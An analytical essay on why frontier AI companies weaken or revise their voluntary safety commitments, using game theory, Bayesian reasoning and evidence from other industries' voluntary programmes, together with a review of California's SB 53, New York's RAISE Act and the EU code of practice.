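By refusing, Anthropic put at risk a $200 million contract and all of its customers' Pentagon work. During the dispute, its rival OpenAI made a deal to put its models on the military's classified network, as Tom's Hardware reported. The deal alone does not show whether OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused.

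But Anthropic may also have gained from the dispute. Months earlier, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* had described the company's limits on law enforcement as part of an effort to look like the responsible one. In its reply to Hegseth, the company thanked members of the public for their support. If the benefit to its reputation would have led even an uncommitted company to refuse 60% of the time, the observer in the example should raise their estimate only to 60%. The higher figure is closer to the truth, because Anthropic refused before it knew how the courts or its customers would react, and so probably did not expect to gain overall.

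OpenAI and Google removed their bans before any customer threatened them over one, so nobody knows whether they would have kept the bans under such pressure. Their revisions do show that both companies wanted to be free to take defence work, and the contracts that followed support this.

Anthropic's refusal is also better evidence of its commitment to these two limits than of how it treats its promises in general. On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic published a version of its safety framework that dropped its well-known commitment to pause. Two days later, it refused to give up the two limits, even though refusing hurt the company.

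## Testing explanations for the revisions

Two days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in 2025, and a year later it cancelled a release that the framework would probably have allowed. These decisions are hard to explain with a single motive. At least five explanations are possible: competition, learning from experience, approaching thresholds that would have cost the company money, political and legal change, and new priorities or owners.

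If one of these caused a revision, it should have left some traces.

| Cause | Timing | Direction | Disclosure | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | After rivals catch up or loosen their own rules | Weaker where acting alone is costly | Open, since a rival's conduct is a respectable reason | Conditions about competitors |
| Learning | After tests, incidents or failed attempts to comply | Both stronger and weaker | Open, with technical reasons | A better way to reach the same goal |
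| Approaching thresholds | Shortly before an expensive rule would apply | Weaker in that rule, with little change elsewhere | Quiet or highly technical | Cheaper duties, such as reports |
| Politics and law | After elections, new laws or officials' demands | Toward what officials want, and vaguer where the company could be liable | Formal, sometimes only in legal documents | Separate compliance documents |
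| New priorities or owners | Around funding rounds, restructurings or changes of leadership | Weaker across several unrelated promises | As little as possible | Nothing, or something that costs owners less |

The timing of a revision is usually a better test of why a company made it than the official reason. The company chooses its explanation, but it has less control over when a threshold approaches or an investor sets terms.

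### How well each explanation fits

Competition best explains the content of the new clauses. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on The Midas Project's monitoring, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

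Competition explains the timing much less well, because the companies were already rivals when they made the original promises. It also doesn't always weaken promises. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected about the responsible practice that drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Competition should therefore strengthen promises that are easy to keep and attract staff, and weaken those that would put a company behind. Most of the revisions fit this pattern. OpenAI's cancelled release doesn't, because the company lost time while rivals kept releasing models.

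Learning explains many of the smaller edits. By Zhu's counts, the revisions at Meta and Google DeepMind went in both directions, which is what we would expect if the companies were correcting mistakes. Learning also explains part of Anthropic's rewrite. Karnofsky says the original policy assumed that tests would show when a model became dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and without a clear line between the two, a rule that requires a company to stop at one works badly.

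A company that revises a commitment because it has learned something has good reason to say so, but OpenAI gave no reason for dropping its promise of independent audits. Companies can also overstate what they have learned. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* Altman's view that the older safety frameworks focused mainly on releasing finished models and missed what happens during development. But Anthropic's first policy covered training, and OpenAI's 2023 framework limited further development of the most dangerous models.

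Anthropic's timing closely fits the explanation that companies weaken commitments as they approach thresholds that trigger burdensome requirements. It loosened parts of its policy two months and then eight days before its first ASL-3 model, and dropped its promise to pause two weeks after writing that it could barely rule out the next research threshold. Revisions meant only to fix mistakes would also cluster at such moments, but they should tighten lax rules too, and only the first of these three revisions added a threshold.

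At other companies, the same pressure seems to have changed how they read their rules and not the rules themselves. Gallagher describes three cases:

- One week after xAI set its 50% limit on lying, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.
- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. The framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act alone over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
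- Google promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When an updated Gemini mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from the base model's 31.1%, a spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied, and later that Google had done more.

The Midas Project looks for failures, so these cases don't show how often companies read their rules narrowly. But they do show that counting edits understates the effect of thresholds that are expensive to comply with, because a company can reinterpret a rule instead of rewriting it.

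Political change explains some revisions better than others. Google removed its list of banned weapons uses within weeks of President Trump's inauguration, but OpenAI and Meta had loosened their military bans while Joe Biden was president. Law explains where companies put their promises better than why they weakened them. Gallagher reports that just before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to comply with it. Anthropic had not filed its detailed policy under the law, so fear of penalties is a poor explanation for its dropping the pause promise from that policy two months later. Disappointment with politics is a better explanation, because Karnofsky had hoped that governments would turn such policies into law, but by 2026 they had enacted little that required specific, ambitious safeguards.

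A change in priorities or owners best explains the revisions to OpenAI's promises to share the benefits of AGI. Investors made their funding conditional on ending the profit caps, and the company replaced the caps with something that cost those investors less. This explanation fits Anthropic less well. If the company had simply come to care less about safety, it should have made concessions in several areas at once. Instead it refused the Pentagon, and from April, two months after giving up a promise, it took the expensive step of moving about 150 product engineers to security work (Fortune, 2026).

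Most plausibly, competition shaped the new clauses, Anthropic wrote them when it did largely because its models were approaching capability thresholds, and investors ended OpenAI's profit caps. The evidence can't establish much more than that. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and called companies' voluntary commitments the weakest design. Rost warned, however, that six cases can reveal patterns but not causes. This warning applies even more to a handful of companies that copy one another's policies. Competition, model capabilities and investment all increased between 2023 and 2026, so a revision that followed an increase in one usually followed increases in the others.

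### A game with two companies

A simple game shows why competition could lead two companies to abandon a promise they both sincerely want to keep. Each company decides whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

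If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. So they both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by pausing.

Now suppose both companies promise to pause, but each can revise its promise without penalty. Every number in the table is still the same when they choose, so both still race.

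A large enough penalty for racing can change the outcome. With a penalty of 1.5, a company whose rival pauses gets 2.5 from racing, instead of 4, and 3 from pausing. If its rival races, it gets minus 0.5 from racing, instead of 1, and 0 from pausing. Pausing is now better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, because without a penalty racing gives a company only 1 more than pausing, whatever its rival does. The penalty could be a fine or a loss of staff, customers or reputation.

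A promise that binds only one company leaves that company worse off than no promise at all. If A must pause and B is free, B races and gets 4, while A gets 0. Without the promise, A would have gotten 1. This is essentially Anthropic's argument against its old policy, and it is correct within the game.

Real companies face this choice more than once, so promises are somewhat more useful than the game suggests. Suppose each company pauses as long as the other does, and races forever after the first betrayal. A company that betrays the other gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one. If the chance of another round is always above one in three, keeping the promise has the higher expected payoff, even without a penalty for breaking it. This holds only if each company can see what the other did and expects later rounds to matter. A company may not expect that if it thinks the winner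 of the race to AGI will stay ahead for good.

Karnofsky makes the more basic objection that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and would not want to join it. In the game, such a company might value racing together at 3 and pausing together at 1. It would then prefer to pause only if the penalty exceeded 3, and it would have no reason to agree to a penalty. If he is right about even one important rival, an agreement among the willing companies would not solve the problem.

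### Conditional promises and the calls for a slowdown

A conditional promise avoids the worst result for the company that makes it. Suppose A binds itself to pause if B pauses and to race if B races. B then gets 3 by pausing and 1 by racing, so it pauses, and both get 3. For this to work, A must be able to see what B is doing. B must also believe that A will keep its word, even though A could get 4 by racing once B has paused.

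Competitor clauses in safety frameworks partly share this structure. They protect a company from being the only careful one, but they do little to reassure rivals, since each company judges for itself whether the condition holds. With more than two companies, a single careless one could release all the others from their promises.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to support a slowdown on conditions of this kind. Anthropic argued in June that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* described this as asking the industry to agree on a brake before it needs one. OpenAI held that week that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules.

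Employees of the leading AI companies then pressed for more in a public statement. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed it, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the statement for asking companies to prepare for a later slowdown without demanding an immediate one.

The two chief executives' positions moved closer in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Outside evaluators could provide the visibility that a conditional promise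 needs, and Amodei presents them as the way to verify any later agreement on pace.

Altman matched the commitment on evaluators within a day (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days later he went a little further, writing that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin, and that it would write safety cases before training runs it expected to increase capabilities significantly. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed remaining obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, including competition with China, the profit motive and opposition from Trump.

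Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to produce less, or more slowly, may be breaking it. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Later that month, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The companies would face even greater legal risk if they agreed to punish whoever raced, creating the game's penalty themselves. The European Union offers little help because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin noted.

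On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic, acting alone, will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will therefore wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it would accept if everyone had to wait. The gap is a rough measure of how much of a disadvantage it considers acting alone, though Anthropic also calls the short wait an experiment.

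Critics thought the offer was far too small. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the wider strategy, arguing that a company that must stay near the front to influence its rivals also encourages them to speed up. He considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

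OpenAI announced a different condition the same day. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. The limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow. A waiting period is much easier to check, because a date is less open to dispute than a comparison of intelligence. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* also predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every leading developer to agree.

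The conditional parts of these statements are weak evidence of what either company would do, weaker than the unilateral parts. Outsiders will be able to find out whether the evaluators have real access, and the evaluators may be able to find out whether Anthropic waits.

### How far one revision should change an estimate

When a company weakens a promise, an outsider can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to estimate how likely it is that the company's priorities have changed. This requires estimates of how likely a change in priorities seemed before the revision, how likely the revision would be if priorities had changed, and how likely it would be if they hadn't.

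The following figures are purely illustrative. Imagine 100 companies, and suppose that priorities have changed at 30 of them.

| What the outsider sees | Probability if priorities changed | Probability if not | Companies out of 100 | Chance that priorities changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent weakening | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15 changed, 7 unchanged | 68% |
| Announced weakening | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9 changed, 14 unchanged | 39% |
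| No weakening | 0.2 | 0.7 | 6 changed, 49 unchanged | 11% |

Half of the 30 companies that changed their priorities weaken a promise silently (15), as do a tenth of the 70 that didn't (7). So of the 22 companies with a silent weakening, 15 have changed their priorities, or 68%. By the same arithmetic, an announced weakening raises the estimate that a company has changed its priorities only from 30% to 39%.

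The ratio between the two probabilities matters more than their size. In this example, a silent weakening is five times as likely at a company that has changed strategy as at one that hasn't, while an announced weakening is only one and a half times as likely.

Carelessness is the most important of several things that could make these numbers wrong. It may be why OpenAI's changelog also omitted a promise that the company had strengthened. If companies whose strategy hadn't changed weakened promises without saying so 30% of the time instead of 10%, the estimate would rise only to 42%.

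The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. An outsider who began at 10% would reach 36% after a silent weakening, and one who began at 60%, perhaps because the company had just restructured, would reach 88%.

Counting every edit as separate evidence would also be a mistake. Two independent silent weakenings would raise the estimate from 30% to 91%. But if one editor cut both promises while shortening a document, the second cut adds almost no evidence. The same is true when one company copies a clause from another.

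A revision's value as evidence depends on what the company changed as well as whether it disclosed the change. Anthropic announced the end of its pause promise and explained it at length, but that promise was the centre of the policy, and a company with unchanged priorities would be less likely to remove it than to adjust a testing interval. An outsider should therefore use a higher ratio for this revision than the table gives for announced revisions. The table also assumes that every company with unchanged priorities meant its promises. Some may never have intended to keep them, and a revision by one of those companies would reveal its strategy but not a change in it.

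### Insiders' accounts and official reasons

Karnofsky's account is most useful where it counts against his employer, Anthropic. Gallagher quotes him as writing that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked dangerous capabilities. An employee has little reason to invent that. He also wrote that he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but an employee would probably say that whether or not it was true. Karnofsky is also married to one of Anthropic's co-founders. He can explain why he wanted the policy changed, but he is a less reliable source on why everyone else agreed.

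Official reasons need a similar test. Blaming competitors would be convenient for a company whether they had really forced the revision or it simply wanted to move faster, so the explanation does little to show which is true. A reason is more informative if outsiders can check it. Anthropic, for instance, relied on RAND's published judgment that no company could yet reach the highest level of security, and RAND had no obvious interest in excusing Anthropic.

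Predictions have an advantage over both kinds of explanation because nobody can fit them to an outcome that is still unknown. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", in a passage that Gallagher quotes. They were largely right about the pause promise. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns, which fits OpenAI's profit caps very well but Anthropic's recent experience less well. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its delay in November 2026. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company for caution.

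Gallagher goes further than Hermle and Leicht, concluding that rules companies write for themselves "will converge on the weakest rules". The record doesn't support this as a general law. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation after OpenAI dropped persuasion, and many of the revisions strengthened individual promises.

### What voluntary policies can still show

A voluntary policy can be worth reading even if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient, because it records how the company currently weighs risks against other goals. Outsiders can criticise the reasoning, compare it with other companies' and notice when it changes.

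On this view, a company that lowers a standard at the last minute isn't necessarily doing something scandalous. Nobody fully understood the risks when the companies wrote their first frameworks, and a company that learns more as a threshold approaches might honestly decide that a lower standard is enough. But a biased company would also lower the standard, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a revision is honest or biased. That is a good reason to want something stronger than voluntary policies, but not a reason to prefer that companies publish nothing.

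One good reply is that part of the value of publishing a policy early is that people can object before the company acts on it, and a change made days before a launch takes that opportunity away. Another is that companies encouraged people to treat these documents as commitments. If a policy only describes current thinking, the company should say so on the first page, before anyone relies on it to choose an employer or oppose a law.

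The defence also depends on companies keeping their policies up to date. Three months after Karnofsky began pushing to drop the promise to pause, Anthropic's version 2.2 still contained it. He later wrote that he wished the change had come much faster. For at least part of the nine months before version 3.0, the policy probably no longer reflected Anthropic's thinking.

Without promising anything more ambitious, companies could make their policies more useful in this role by explaining what each policy is for and how they will revise it, and by publishing proposed changes for comment before adopting them. Even a short comment period would give outsiders time to object to a lower standard before a company released a model under it.

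## Evidence from promises in other industries

Too few companies build the most advanced AI models for anyone to calculate how often a weakened promise comes before a change in conduct. Other industries have thousands of companies and decades of records, which researchers have used to test two assumptions that people make when they read AI companies' policies closely. The assumption that changed wording predicts what will happen to a company has held up better than the assumption that joining a voluntary programme changes how a company behaves.

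### Annual reports that change

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file annual and quarterly reports, and most reuse much of their old text. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) tested whether companies do worse after they change that text. They compared each of about 345,000 filings from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's filing for the same period a year earlier.

They used four measures of similarity. One of them, Jaccard similarity, is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both texts together. Cohen and colleagues illustrate it by comparing two sentences with "We expect demand to increase":

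| Second sentence | Words shared | Different words in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We expect worldwide demand to increase" | 5 | 6 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| "We expect weakness in sales" | 2 | 8 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

Each month the researchers sorted companies into five groups by how much their text had changed. An investor who bought shares in the group that had changed least and bet against the group that had changed most would have gained between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, depending on how change was measured, or up to 7% a year. For changes to the risk factors section alone, the gain was as high as 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year. This is the paper's best-known figure, but it is the highest of many estimates, and Cohen and colleagues call their results for separate sections suggestive rather than definitive.

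Share prices barely moved when the filings came out, but fell over the following months as the bad news behind the new wording became public. Companies that had changed their text more also had lower profits and sales two quarters later.

Baxter, a medical products company, is the paper's main example. It had warned in an earlier filing of possible "additional charges" related to one of its drug pumps. In February 2010 it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not react. Two months later *The New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

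The pattern was weaker when more people had downloaded both the new filing and the previous year's, presumably to compare them. It was also concentrated among companies that did not use phrases like "compared to last year" to point out what had changed. Readers reacted sooner when someone made the change easy to see, which is good evidence that changelogs and text comparisons are useful.

The exact returns may no longer hold. *Peer-reviewed theory does not help predict the cross-section of stock returns* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2023) found that published methods for predicting returns typically lose half or more of their power after publication. But if this is because investors have learned to compare filings, the edits are still just as informative, even though trading on them no longer brings an easy profit.

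Neither the returns nor the measures reveal much about a single document. A difference of half a percent a month is meaningful across thousands of companies, but one company's shares can easily move that much in a morning. The measures also don't account for meaning. Suppose an AI company promises, "We will pause training if safeguards are not ready." Changing "will" to "may" removes the commitment but leaves a similarity of 0.80, while changing "if safeguards" to "when protections" barely alters the meaning but lowers the similarity to 0.64. For a dozen safety frameworks, it is better to have a person read every edit.

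### Why required filings reveal more than web pages

A listed company must file a report every year, even if it has nothing new to say, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. Most such lawsuits accuse companies of hiding bad news, so the threat of being sued pushes companies to add warnings they would rather not publish. Cohen and colleagues think this may partly explain why 86% of the changes they examined were negative in tone.

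An AI company editing a voluntary policy is under much less pressure of this kind. It chooses when to edit the page and what to mention, so an unchanged page, like Anthropic's in the months before it dropped its promise to pause, may only mean that nobody has updated it. Unchanged text in a required filing is more reassuring because the company had a duty to disclose new problems and apparently found none.

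In annual reports, the informative edit is usually an added warning, whereas in AI policies it is usually a weakened or missing promise. *Lazy Prices* also measured outcomes such as profits and share prices, which managers don't simply choose as they choose a strategy. Its findings support paying attention to edits, but they don't establish that a company that deletes a promise has changed its strategy.

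### Emissions targets that disappeared

Corporate climate targets are a closer match because they are voluntary promises about conduct with deadlines. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. They used the companies' own reports to CDP, which collects climate disclosures, and kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

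By the deadline, 633 companies (61%) had met their targets and 88 (8%) had reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) had stopped reporting on their targets without saying they had met them. Jiang and colleagues left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether, so these 320 were still answering the survey. Only 15% of them stopped reporting on their targets in 2020, so the pandemic is a poor explanation for most cases.

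Finnair, the Finnish airline, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when the year arrived. It had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). A company that replaces a target in this way may have become more ambitious, and Jiang and colleagues think some of the 320 companies had. But the new deadline also means that years will pass before anyone can say the company broke its promise.

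The study provides a rough measure of how strongly silence about a target suggests that a company missed it, which AI policies cannot provide. Among companies that reported an outcome, 12% had missed their target. For the silent companies that had promised an absolute cut in emissions, the researchers could work out the result from other disclosures, and 63% would have missed. A missed target was therefore about five times as likely among these silent companies as among those that reported. Silence was still far from proof of a missed target, since more than a third of these silent companies had cut their emissions enough to meet theirs.

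The media covered three of the 88 missed targets and none of the 320 disappearances. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction to either kind of failure in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Announcing the targets had improved both media coverage and ratings, but the kind of penalty that kept both companies honest in the two-company game was too small here for the researchers to detect.

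Only three companies' failures made the news, and all three companies had admitted them in their own sustainability reports. Two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, got headlines about their failures, and their shares then fell by about 6% and 4% relative to what the market would predict. Two cases prove little, and other news may have moved the shares, but if the pattern is general, companies that admit a failure do worse than companies that don't mention it.

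Targets disappeared more often in countries where environmental disclosure was mandatory. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there face more pressure to succeed, which makes dropping a target more attractive than publicly missing it. A general duty to disclose evidently doesn't prevent this if companies can still choose which old promises to report on.

### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

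The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles AI companies' joint pledges. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The US industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme included more than 100 management practices but no numerical target for cutting pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled one for falling short.

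*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members became cleaner. It used a government inventory of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Members started out dirtier than other companies and then improved more slowly, though the gap widened by only about 6% of a standard deviation each year. King and Lenox also compared companies before and after they joined or left, and found no significant effect, but too few companies had switched for this to be a sensitive test. They cautiously concluded that the programme had probably not helped, and were less sure that it had done harm. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could truthfully have reported large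 reductions that had nothing to do with its pledge.

One objection is that dirtier companies may have joined because they had more trouble cutting pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on all of a company's plants becoming members when the company joins. For example, if Dow Chemical joined because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, its Louisiana plant also became a member, for reasons unrelated to that plant's pollution. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme comes closer to isolating the effect of membership.

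Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. That would cancel nearly four years of progress for the average plant in the sample, which was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in an earlier draft of their paper, which covered fewer plants, an increase appeared only in some versions of the analysis. King and Lenox offer a plausible reason why membership might do harm. It can protect a company that has an accident, because the company can point to the programme as proof that it took care, and it can make it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

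Responsible Care's record looks better on accidents than on pollution. Economists who studied the same period found fewer accidents at members' plants, though the size of the reduction depended heavily on the statistical method. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the damage from routine pollution falls on other people. A programme that mainly spreads good advice may well help companies prevent accidents but do little to reduce pollution.

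### Adding outside certification

From 2005 the association required members to be certified by outside auditors by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in emissions at members' plants after the requirement with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. These results make a large benefit unlikely, though a modest one is still possible.

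The auditors' task explains much of this. According to a draft of a study by Vidovic and colleagues (2013), the standard required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but did not specify how low emissions should be. A heavily polluting plant could therefore pass if its procedures were well kept. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. The later studies suggest this credit was premature, at least for emissions and accidents.

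The lesson for AI is to ask what an outside reviewer will check. An auditor who confirms that an AI company followed its own safety framework does roughly what the chemical auditors did. METR went further in its reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and judged whether the company's argument about the danger was sound.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Responsible Care began with about 130 members, which could be compared with well over a thousand companies outside the programme. Nearly all the leading AI developers signed the Seoul pledge at about the same time, so there are hardly any non-signatories to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same difficulty with voluntary programmes in other concentrated industries. Even if an AI pledge were very effective, its effects would be hard to distinguish from improvements the companies would have made anyway.

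The kinds of companies that join voluntary programmes may also differ between industries. Dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join, perhaps to deflect scrutiny, whereas the first AI companies to sign the White House commitments were probably those that the promises already suited. So a finding that members of a voluntary programme did worse than non-members doesn't automatically apply to AI.

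Measurement is a bigger problem. The pollution studies rely on a law that requires plants to report how many pounds of each chemical they emit. There is no equivalent measure of the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, and there is no data on catastrophes that have not happened yet. Existing scores for AI companies mostly record disclosures and procedures, which Responsible Care's members could also point to.

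AI also changes faster than these other industries. A target set in 2015 for 2020 still meant the same thing in 2020, but a safety framework written two years ago may describe tests that current models pass easily. We should therefore expect many honest revisions, and a rewritten framework is weaker evidence of trouble than a rewritten annual report from a company whose business has hardly changed.

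Reputation matters in both cases, but AI companies get far more attention than the average company with an emissions target. Anthropic could not drop its promise to pause without a public argument. The climate study is probably a better guide to small promises, such as the independent audits that OpenAI quietly dropped. Attention is also a limited safeguard. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies shared an interest in their industry's reputation, which a trade association can protect by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

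They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which one detailed study credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Like AI, nuclear power had few companies, and they feared that one disaster would hurt them all. But regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator backed the institute. Twice the institute chose to show the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI companies compete much harder than nuclear utilities did, so a voluntary programme for them would probably need a regulator's backing even more.

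## What changes when a promise has legal force

The nuclear industry's institute could turn to a regulator with the power to shut down a plant. AI companies' safety frameworks gained some similar backing on 1 January 2026, when California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can now be fined.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

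Such a company must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from models it uses only internally. The law mostly requires the company to do what it has written, and does not itself set the thresholds or specify the safeguards.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't need permission or have to give advance notice. Anthropic's change to its security standard eight days before it released its first ASL-3 model would have met this requirement, because the company published the new text with a reason. A company might loosen a safeguard, release a model under the looser version, and publish the change and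 its justification four weeks later, although California could argue that the previously published version still applied until then.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. In the two-company game, a penalty works only if it exceeds what a company gains by racing, and a few weeks' lead over a rival is probably worth far more than $1 million. If a court finds that a company broke a safety law, the damage to its reputation could matter more than the fine.

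The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. This protection may help enforcement more than the fine does, because outsiders can rarely see whether a company followed its own procedures.

### New York and the European Union

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act.

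| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the European Commission has been able to fine companies under the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
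| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's maximum fine is much more likely to influence a large company. It would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. But the fine is for breaking the AI Act, and a company that departs from the code can still try to show that it complied with the Act another way.

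The EU is also stricter about revisions. According to Zhu, signatories must send each updated framework to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed. Zhu points out that neither this rule nor California's requires a company to list every commitment it has changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy ran to more than 14,000 words, but for 58 of the 86 material changes Zhu counted, readers could not learn from it that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

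By the same measure, companies failed to identify 60% of material changes in three revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five made after. This is weak evidence that the law has failed, because eight revisions are very few. The later five also include one by Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover, and Anthropic's version 3.0, which is not the document Anthropic wrote to comply with the law.

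### Older laws and agreements

Laws against deceiving consumers can also apply to broken promises. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main such law in the US, brought a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and shared information it had collected under the old one. Gateway Learning settled the case. An AI company that did the same with its users' data would run the same risk. A safety framework is harder to enforce this way, because most of the people it is supposed to protect never bought anything in reliance on it.

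Agreements with attorneys general are easier to enforce because they name a company and specify its duties. OpenAI can't unilaterally rewrite the terms of its restructuring.

### The first alleged violations

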